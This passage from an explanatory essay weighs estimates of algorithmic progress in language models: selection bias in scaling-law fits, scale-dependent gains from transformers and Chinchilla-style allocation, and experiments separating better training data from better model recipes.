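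Some later publications still use the narrower range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the interval in the first version. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 8.4-month figure with the original interval, alongside the nine-month figure for images. Readers of either could think the rate is known to within about a factor of three.

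### Why compute still contributed more

At the estimated rate, better methods for language models had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as increasing training compute about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Together, these gains increased effective compute about 22-billion-fold, or 10.3 powers of ten. By this measure, compute contributed six of those powers of ten, or 58%, and methods contributed the other 42%.

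Compute appears to matter even more when Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the credit for the drop in perplexity from one model to a later one. Scaling up models and data accounts for 60–95% of the gains, and better methods for 5–40%. Methods account for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, to a 2016 version called an LSTM. Their share is 24% from the 2012 network to GPT-3, and only 7% from an early transformer from 2018 to GPT-3. These shares come from single best estimates, and the researchers offer them as illustrations.

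Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate at which methods improved had changed after various cutoff years, and found no sign of a slowdown after 2018. The share of progress due to methods fell because compute budgets grew unusually fast around then. Compute had also become more important over time in image recognition.

The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Testing it directly would require training a 2014 design with an enormous budget, or matching a large old model with a tiny new one. They caution that their results don't show that a tiny new model could do this. Some methods work only at large scale and others stop helping there, so it may not be valid to multiply gains measured in different years.

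They also estimated the gain from the transformer by giving transformers their own factor in the formula. In the final version, that gain is equivalent to 9.6 times more compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. At a threefold gain per year, this equals about two years of ordinary progress, or a bit under a quarter of the total on a logarithmic scale. The rest would have to come from many smaller improvements, better data and the other changes that the date stands for.

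### How developers' choices can bias the estimate

The augmented scaling law assumes that all models published at the same time use equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe. Mertens and colleagues later measured large efficiency gaps between developers, which supports the point.

Developers choose their compute budgets after trying out their methods, for example in small experiments. A model's compute may therefore be related to the quality of its methods, which the researchers fitting the formula cannot see. Differences in quality would only add noise if they were unrelated to compute.

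Whitfill works through a simplified case in which only the data term of the scaling law matters. Taking logarithms gives:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

The new term ε represents how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the typical methods of that date. Ho and colleagues could not observe ε, so their formula leaves it out. The estimates of β and b are therefore accurate only if ε is unrelated to D.

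Suppose that developers with better methods also train on more data. Their models have low losses for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high. Training sets also grew over the years, so with β too high, the fit attributes too much of the improvement over time to data, and the estimate of b is too low. The rate of progress is b/β, so both errors make progress in methods look slower than it was.

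If developers with better methods use less data, the bias reverses. Models trained on little data do surprisingly well, so the benefit of data looks small. Improvement that came from more data is then attributed to the date, which makes progress in methods look faster than it was.

Whitfill finds bias in either direction plausible. A company with strong data engineering probably has both a large dataset and good training methods, which would make the estimates too low. But a company whose methods are already good enough to beat its competitors has less reason to pay for a larger training run, which would make the estimates too high.

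To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave a rate of only 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. (These are continuous growth rates, equivalent to yearly factors of about 1.6, 1.2 and 2.5.) The size of the bias depends on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking the numbers too seriously. Still, Ho and colleagues' estimate for data was about 90% a year, and a true rate of half that, combined with a moderate negative correlation, would have produced much the same result.

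### A possible ninefold overstatement

One comparison suggests that the estimates are too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed, so that developers' choices cannot bias the result, give a β of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is b/β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

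The correction applies to the growth rate, which is a logarithm. Progress of 3 times a year is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. A ninth of that is 0.12, which corresponds to progress of about 1.13 times a year. The compute needed for a given performance would then fall by about 12% a year and take almost six years to halve. Over nine years, a gain of about 20,000-fold would shrink to threefold. If that were right, better methods would have contributed very little compared with compute.

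The gap in exponents probably has other causes. One possible cause is that the experiments measured how quickly the removable part of the loss falls, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves out E, the part that cannot be removed. Its exponents therefore describe the total loss, which falls more slowly in percentage terms. Ho and colleagues did not think this explained much, because they got similar exponents when they included E.

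Ho and colleagues' own explanation is the size of the models. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. They also note that their fit implies an exponent of about 0.05 for loss against compute. A scaling law that OpenAI researchers derived from controlled experiments in 2020 has an exponent of 0.048, so a small exponent can appear without any selection by developers.

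Whitfill's equations give another reason to doubt the ninefold figure, which is calculated by correcting β but not b, although the same selection would distort both. In the simplified case, if selection had lowered β from 0.37 to 0.04, it would also have raised b by about 0.33 times the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. The fitted b was only 0.036, so the true value would be positive only if training sets had grown by less than about 12% a year. The simulation results imply that they grew about 2.6-fold a year. Selection strong enough to explain the whole gap would therefore mean that methods had been getting worse, which is hard to believe. Selection could still explain part of the gap, and the simulation shows that even moderate selection matters, but ninefold is a poor estimate of the bias.

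### Evidence that avoids the fitted exponent

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, partly because different approaches, including estimates from newer models, give similarly fast rates. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because nearly all the estimates are observational, and if developers' choices bias one of them, they probably bias the others in the same direction.

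A comparison of two OpenAI models is more helpful. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, released in 2020, although both used the same training compute. Ho estimates from this difference that progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 2 to 5 each year. At 1.13 times a year, five years of progress would be worth less than a doubling of compute, which could hardly produce such a large improvement. But the newer model also benefited from better data and post-training, and the comparison covers only one benchmark.

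Evidence from older models points to a rate between these extremes. In the final version of their study, Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched an earlier model's loss with less compute. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months to match Megatron-LM, a large Nvidia model, and every 16.6 months to match ALiBi, a later transformer. That is a reduction by factors of 2.0 and 1.7 a year. The method doesn't need an exponent, but each estimate comes from a handful of models, and selecting those that used little compute may exaggerate progress.

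Hernandez and Brown's image experiments give a similar figure, a halving time of 16 months, or a factor of 1.7 a year. They retrained the networks themselves, so the original developers' budgets could not bias the result. Methods therefore probably improved by much more than a factor of 1.13 a year, but the evidence for a factor as high as 3 is considerably weaker.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues reduces the bias in another way. It includes a developer effect, which keeps lasting differences between companies from distorting the estimated effect of compute. But it can't correct for a company saving its largest budgets for its most promising methods.

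### What experiments and instruments would add

More observational data would not settle the matter. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that observational data alone cannot test the assumption that hidden quality is unrelated to compute. A larger sample narrows the interval around an estimate, but the estimate may still be biased. In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments in a newsletter article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

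In a suitable experiment, researchers would train the standard methods of, say, 2014, 2018 and 2023 on the same data with the same series of compute budgets, then score them on the same test. Since the researchers would set every budget, a method's quality could not influence how much compute it received. The results would show directly how much less compute each newer method needs, and whether the saving changes with scale. Repeating the runs with training data from different years would separate the effect of better data from that of better methods.

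Cost limits such experiments to small models. König and colleagues report that small runs can predict the loss of much larger ones. DeepSeek, for example, accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But predictions often fail when the data or other parts of the training procedure change, and comparing methods from different years means changing many of these at once. Researchers would still need a few large runs to check the result.

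Whitfill also suggests using what economists call an instrument, which here would be an outside event that changes how much compute developers use but not how good their methods are. A late delivery of chips might qualify. If it forced some developers to halve their training runs at short notice, comparing their models with those of unaffected developers would show what compute contributes when methods stay the same. Researchers could then use that figure in place of the exponent that selection may have distorted.

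A long shortage would not work as well, because developers would have time to adapt, and their methods could then change along with the amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting limit on compute, developers might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

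## Do better methods pay off only at large scale?

Gundlach and colleagues trained models with old and new methods on the same data and across the same range of compute budgets, though the models were all very small. They conclude that most of the measured progress in methods comes from two changes whose benefit grows with training compute. If they are right, better methods would have achieved much less without growth in compute, and nobody can cleanly separate the contributions of the two.

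### Small improvements to the transformer

They first tested components one at a time to look for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Their ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, which a modern transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| Component | What it does | Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | sets how strongly each unit responds to its input | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
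| Position encoding | gives the network the order of the tokens | sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation | keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | applied before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training | several common schedules | under 1.05 |
| Optimiser | turns errors into adjustments of the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

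None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate the original 2017 transformer. Based on the separate gains, this "retro" version should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They attribute the difference to components having to fit together. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines exaggerates how much engines have improved. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7.

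The largest change was the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM compresses all the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on every earlier token. The modern transformer's 7.9-fold gain over the older design includes this change, because the older design was an LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the gains they had measured by published estimates for changes they could not test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The result is about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

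### How a gain can grow with compute

The missing factor could come from gains that grow with scale. Suppose that the removable part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.08 under an old method and −0.10 under a new one:

old: R = a · C_old^(−0.08)

new: R = b · C_new^(−0.10)

Setting the two equal gives the compute each method needs for the same result. C_new is proportional to C_old^0.8, so the compute-equivalent gain, C_old/C_new, is proportional to C_old^0.2. Each tenfold increase in the old method's compute raises the gain by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Over five such increases, a gain of 5 becomes 50, even though neither method has changed. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

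The gain looks like it grows slightly faster when measured against the new method's compute. It is then proportional to C_new^0.25, so it rises by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in that compute.

To measure the real exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and both versions of the transformer at several sizes on the same collection of web text. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. By the calculation above, the retro transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

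The two transformers have nearly the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements made after 2017 as a constant gain. If that small difference is real, it would roughly double the contribution of those improvements by the time compute reached 2023 levels.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second change that pays off at scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger models. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected the rule in the paper that introduced their model Chinchilla. In the version of their formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with the same increase in compute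 should make the model 2.8 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as many tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this change without training any models. They took Chinchilla's scaling law as correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With the budget they use for 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 43 billion tokens of text, and a removable loss of 0.53. Chinchilla's rule gives a model with about 6 billion parameters, trained on 370 billion tokens, and a removable loss of 0.43. A developer following Chinchilla's rule could reach 0.53 with about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.7 times less compute, so the gain is 3.7.

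The two rules differ more as compute budgets grow. The same formulas give a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The reconstructed total

Extending the fitted curves to the 2023 budget gives the following gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer balanced by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
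| Everything treated as independent of scale, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. From 2012 to 2023, the total amounts to a gain of about a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues think the remaining gap, a factor of 6.5, could come from better data and tokenizers, errors in the exponents, or many small innovations they did not examine.

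These figures come from the latest version of the study. The first version gave a total gain of 6,930-fold for the same years, and publications that cite earlier versions give other numbers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes a total gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. The required compute halves about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even at fixed compute, nearly all of the gain comes from the switch to transformers.

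For very small models, progress looks slower still. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together may be worth only a factor of 20, compared with the factor of 32 that Moore's law would have given in ten years.

### Why the rate depends on the reference method

If gains grow with compute, there is no single rate at which methods improve, because the rate depends on which model they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way but trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

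This affects the estimates based on publication dates. Ho and colleagues' main formula has the same exponents for old and new methods. As budgets grew, transformers pulled further ahead of older designs because of that growth, but the formula could attribute the widening gap to a steady flow of new and better methods. An estimate of threefold progress a year may therefore be fairly accurate for the period when budgets were growing but a poor guide to what would have happened without that growth.

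The same problem affects how we divide credit between compute and methods. The transformer gives a 352-fold gain only because developers also trained much larger models. If we count the transformer first, at a small compute budget, we credit it with a less than tenfold gain and compute with the rest, but if we count the growth in compute first, we credit the transformer with the full 352-fold gain.

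### How far the result can be trusted

The largest transformers in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost five powers of ten less than the 2023 budget. The published coefficients approximately reproduce the total if the transformer gets 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. An LSTM would then need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, some eight powers of ten more than the largest LSTM in the study used. Nobody knows whether an LSTM of that size would keep improving at the same rate. If it stopped improving before matching the transformer, no amount of compute would be enough, and the gain would have no finite value.

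Small errors in the exponents also have a large effect over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain throughout, so this finding is more secure than the total.

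The curves fit the data very closely, but Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from the training settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while very little published work covers scaling LSTMs, so better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve. Similarly, researchers long thought the SGD optimiser was much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap by using different settings. However, a 2021 study of speech models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs.

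Gundlach and colleagues probably understate the role of scale because they treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought points to two papers in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates differ too widely for either to be a reliable measure of the gain. But replacing the factor of 2 with 7, the lower estimate, would raise the total to nearly 12,000 and the share from scale-dependent changes to about 97%.

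The experiments may also miss the benefits of some methods, because the models read passages of only 128 tokens, and some important inventions made it practical to work with very long texts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that Gundlach and colleagues leave out several techniques and stop in mid-2023, and guesses that these omissions account for another factor of 2.

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which fits poorly with slow progress at small scale. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed and fairly modest target. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the gain came from the switch from LSTMs. Training time is a looser measure than FLOP because it also falls when software uses chips more fully, and better data may explain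 some of the drop. Even so, a 700-fold fall is hard to reconcile with a 1.33-fold gain from all the tested improvements since 2017. Developers probably found many savings beyond the few components tested.

All of this evidence also concerns pre-training loss, not benchmark scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes measurements from OpenAI in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of that difference, and a study of loss would have shown almost no progress.

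Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably grow with scale. A model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from rewards, and several studies found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But the question is still open, because no one has yet measured the gain at a series of compute budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training. Some methods may lose value with scale. One paper that Forethought cites finds that filtering the training data helps small runs and eventually harms large ones.

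### Whether large gains need large experiments

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that methods that pay off at large scale were historically not discoverable at small scale, and that the biggest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Discovering such methods at small scale might still be possible.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago surveyed the literature and separated advances that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. They tested several on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three advances that help at every scale (layer normalisation, rotary position encodings and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention) gave a combined gain of 3.5. The team classifies the transformer as an advance that needs a lot of compute, and estimates that it gives a gain of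 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Josephson suggests that advances of this kind may account for about 99% of the total gain.

The history of these advances contradicts the claim that researchers needed large experiments to find them. The three largest that Josephson discusses are the transformer, mixture-of-experts, and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it answers. All three already worked in the papers that introduced them, where the main training runs used around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, about a ten-millionth of what the largest runs use now. Later refinements may have needed bigger experiments.

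The team's own tests do not support the claim either. The only advance they tested from the second group was multi-query attention, which did not improve training loss. This was to be expected at any scale, because multi-query attention is designed to save memory when the model is in use. Josephson acknowledges that the team relied partly on the literature to sort the advances into groups, because they did not test each one at several scales.

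Tom Davidson of Forethought had earlier raised a related objection, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that what counts as "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small for a leading company but far beyond what most researchers can afford, and it may be large enough to show which methods will work at larger scale. This is more plausible than the original claim but weaker, since it no longer depends on experiments at the frontier being necessary.

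Josephson's main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million, on more powerful chips. Josephson says DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale. The example shows that a company with a limited budget can use such methods, but it gives little evidence of how much compute it took to find them.

The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the method. The transformer was already several times better than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and its steeper curve was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Those experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2017, so a researcher with modest means could have seen that the transformer's advantage would grow with scale. The advantage of Chinchilla's rule over Kaplan's was much harder to spot,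 because the two still gave nearly the same result at 10²⁰ FLOP. Finding it required either larger runs or a careful fit to many small ones. Judging from famous successes can also mislead, because an advance as large as the transformer is easier to notice in a small experiment than one that improves efficiency by 20%.

### How a company's way of measuring changes the bias

Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across more than a decade of growth in training compute, whereas AI companies probably compare their new methods with those of the year before. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) calculates how much the shorter interval matters, in order to estimate how fast methods would improve if training compute stopped growing.

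Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The natural way to measure progress is to calculate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the 2026 model. If they would need 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

Part of that gain exists only because the new methods had three times as much compute. To exclude that part, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5, and the usual method overstated it by a factor of 1.33.

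Exponents of 0.08 and 0.10 give almost the same correction. The gain grows as the new method's compute to the power 0.25, so tripling compute multiplies the gain by 1.32. If compute had grown 1,000-fold between the two measurements, the factor would be 5.6. The bias is therefore much smaller when a company measures often and updates its reference method each time. A yearly comparison also leaves out the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs, because both years' methods already include the transformer.

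Davidson concludes that the bias in companies' own estimates is probably small. That conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and on the assumption that one year's methods do not scale very differently from the next year's. The bias would be larger for a company that had just found something as important as the transformer.

To replace the invented numbers, Davidson asks companies to publish how well their newest methods perform with the previous generation's compute, and how much compute the older methods would need to match that performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve, and Davidson and a colleague, James Tillman, argue for releasing such data in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*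 (2026). The pre-training losses that Lorica describes, which OpenAI and Anthropic recently shared, are a start. But they come from successive generations of models, so a lower loss could come from new methods, a larger budget or both.

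## The case that better training data is the main improvement

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that data deserves much of the credit usually given to algorithms. Millidge thinks forecasters should treat data as a third cause instead of counting it as part of "algorithmic progress".

### Millidge's argument

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's data. But Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training a model of the same size on more tokens takes more compute, so the example does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge also cites Microsoft's Phi series of small models, which improved a great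 deal through carefully chosen and synthetic data (text written by other models).

Developers now filter web pages much more strictly and add large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions. Much of this synthetic material resembles benchmark tasks. Developers also pay experts to write problems and worked answers. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such material, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers.

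Millidge expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. No company has released such a model, so people can easily mistake the effect of better data for an effect of scale.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho writes that he thinks software progress may be as fast as tenfold a year, which would mean a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The algorithms of the two models do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho calls this the best argument he knows of for the data view. He also thinks better data is the more likely explanation for the gains of the past year, when training compute grew little.

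Millidge admits that the argument is based on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. To test it, Millidge proposes training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, using the same compute.

### Seven model recipes and seven corpora

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a small version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public corpus, or collection of training text. A recipe includes the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The first recipe was GPT-2's and the last was that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to pick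 out the text that most improves a model's performance.

Patel and Han trained models using combinations of recipes and corpora at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. They compared corpora by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss for this comparison because a model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on.

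This gave them a curve of score against compute for each corpus and each recipe. To calculate a gain, they took the older version's score at a given amount of compute and found the least compute the newer version needed to match it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain from data was 12.0-fold, so the newest corpus needed only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the oldest. The gain from model recipes was 3.7-fold.

Patel and Han conclude that data brought 3.24 times as much improvement as recipes, dividing data's 12.0-fold efficiency gain by the 3.7-fold gain from recipes. Because efficiency gains multiply, comparing their logarithms is more natural. Data contributed 1.08 powers of ten and recipes 0.57, so data's contribution was about 1.9 times as large.

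Progress was not steady from year to year. The Pile gave much worse scores than OpenWebText, an earlier corpus. Its makers wanted variety, so they combined 22 sources, including medical and scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Little of this helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Patel and Han expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it has far more text, but they had to extrapolate the curve, so The Pile's gain is less certain than the others. The result shows that a corpus is better or worse only for a particular purpose, and a test of programming or patent law might have reversed the ranking.

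The experiment measured the quality of the text more than its quantity. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses roughly 6 billion tokens under the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, so even OpenWebText was large enough. Developers following that rule would have to repeat OpenWebText with budgets above about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A separate estimate also gives data the largest share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop. The total is measured, but the post guesses at the breakdown, attributing a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software that uses the chips more fully.

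### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han say the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. Their evidence comes from 49 models, one for each pairing of a recipe with a corpus, all trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They fitted a formula in which each score is the sum of an average, a recipe effect and a data effect. The formula explains 88% of the variance, leaving 12% for noise and for interactions between particular recipes and corpora.

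If the gains were fully independent, they would multiply. But when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a much smaller gain:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Yearly gain | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both together, as measured | 1.57 | 15 |

The measured yearly figure has an interval of 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation either way). Over six years, that compounds to between 11 and 20, which is less than half of 44 even at the upper end.

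The 88% measures how well an additive formula fits all 49 scores, most of which come from intermediate years, while the 15-fold gain compares only the oldest recipe on the oldest data with the newest recipe on the newest data. A formula can fit the whole grid well and still be badly wrong about those two extremes. In the invented benchmark used earlier to explain Shapley values, with scores of 40, 50, 55 and 75, an additive formula explains 96% of the variance, even though 10 of the 35 points gained appear only when both causes are present.

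Other differences may add to the gap. The grid used a smaller compute budget than the experiments behind the headline gains, and the gain from better data may change with compute. The grid also had only one training run per cell, and small errors in scores become large errors in estimated compute where the curves are fairly flat.

The 15-fold figure is the better guide to how much compute a developer saved by adopting everything new. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, it also changes how credit is divided between data and recipe. When the new data is added first, it accounts for a factor of 12 and the recipe for only 1.25. When the new recipe is added first, it accounts for a factor of 3.7 and the data for about 4. Data contributes more in both cases, though only barely in the second, and averaging the two on a logarithmic scale gives it 72% of the gain.

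A joint gain of 1.57 times a year is far below the threefold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han suggest that their own models were too small, and the passages too short, to benefit from some of the newer methods. They also used the same tokenizer throughout and left out bought and synthetic data.

### Filtering in larger models

The experiment's largest compute budget was about a fifty-millionth of what the biggest pre-training runs use now. Patel and Han themselves suspect that better data matters less for large models. A large model may be able to learn something useful from almost any text, including poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity.

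Data still makes a clear difference in models that cost thousands of times more to train than theirs. *DataComp-LM (2024)* introduced a competition in which researchers train models on different datasets with a fixed recipe. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens of text, changing only the details of how the text was filtered raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 35% to 44%. With the best dataset, such a model scored 5 points higher than the Llama 2 model of the same size, with a seventh of the compute.

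According to Gundlach and colleagues, the makers of that dataset claim a tenfold efficiency gain, but most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. A 12-fold gain is therefore plausible between a very early corpus and one of the newest, but the usual difference between two web datasets is smaller.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) roughly compares data with architecture at a still larger scale, about 5 × 10²² FLOP. It cites Nvidia's experiments on models with 8 billion parameters. Models trained on Nvidia's own corpus, which combines filtered text with text rewritten by language models, averaged 3 points higher on ten benchmarks than those trained on the DataComp-LM dataset and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered corpus. Allen-Zhu's main change to the architecture, which mixes information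 between neighbouring tokens with little extra compute, added 0.8 points at the same size on a slightly different set of 13 benchmarks. Careful tuning also mattered, as Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer beat Nvidia's by 2.5 points with the same data and compute budget.

Filtering throws away most of the text, a drawback that is easy to miss in small experiments. The DataComp-LM filter keeps only 1–2% of the original web text, or about 3.8 trillion tokens. To train the largest Llama 3.1 model on that dataset, Meta would have had to go through it four times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering (2024)* shows that high-quality text quickly loses value when it is repeated, so the best filter depends on the compute budget. With a small budget, developers should use only the best text. With a larger one, they should also include new text of lower quality rather than keep repeating the best text.

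Small models can still benefit from repeated training data. *Repetition over Diversity (2026)* found that German-language models with 350 million parameters did better after training repeatedly on carefully selected text than after training on a random sample, but only when the selected text was of high enough quality.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested data filtering when compute is plentiful. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often going through it many times. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave a lower loss than the unfiltered text however long training lasted. But from 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text gave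 a lower loss than all five after enough training.

Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models benefited even from added web documents whose words were in random order. A shuffled document still contains some information about which words belong together, because words such as "France" and "Paris" appear in it together.

These results do not mean that developers should stop filtering now, because larger collections of text need more compute before the unfiltered version wins. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl, this would happen at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as they think the largest runs now use. That is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, but it suggests that filtering helps less as budgets grow, so the 12-fold gain is probably too high for the largest models.

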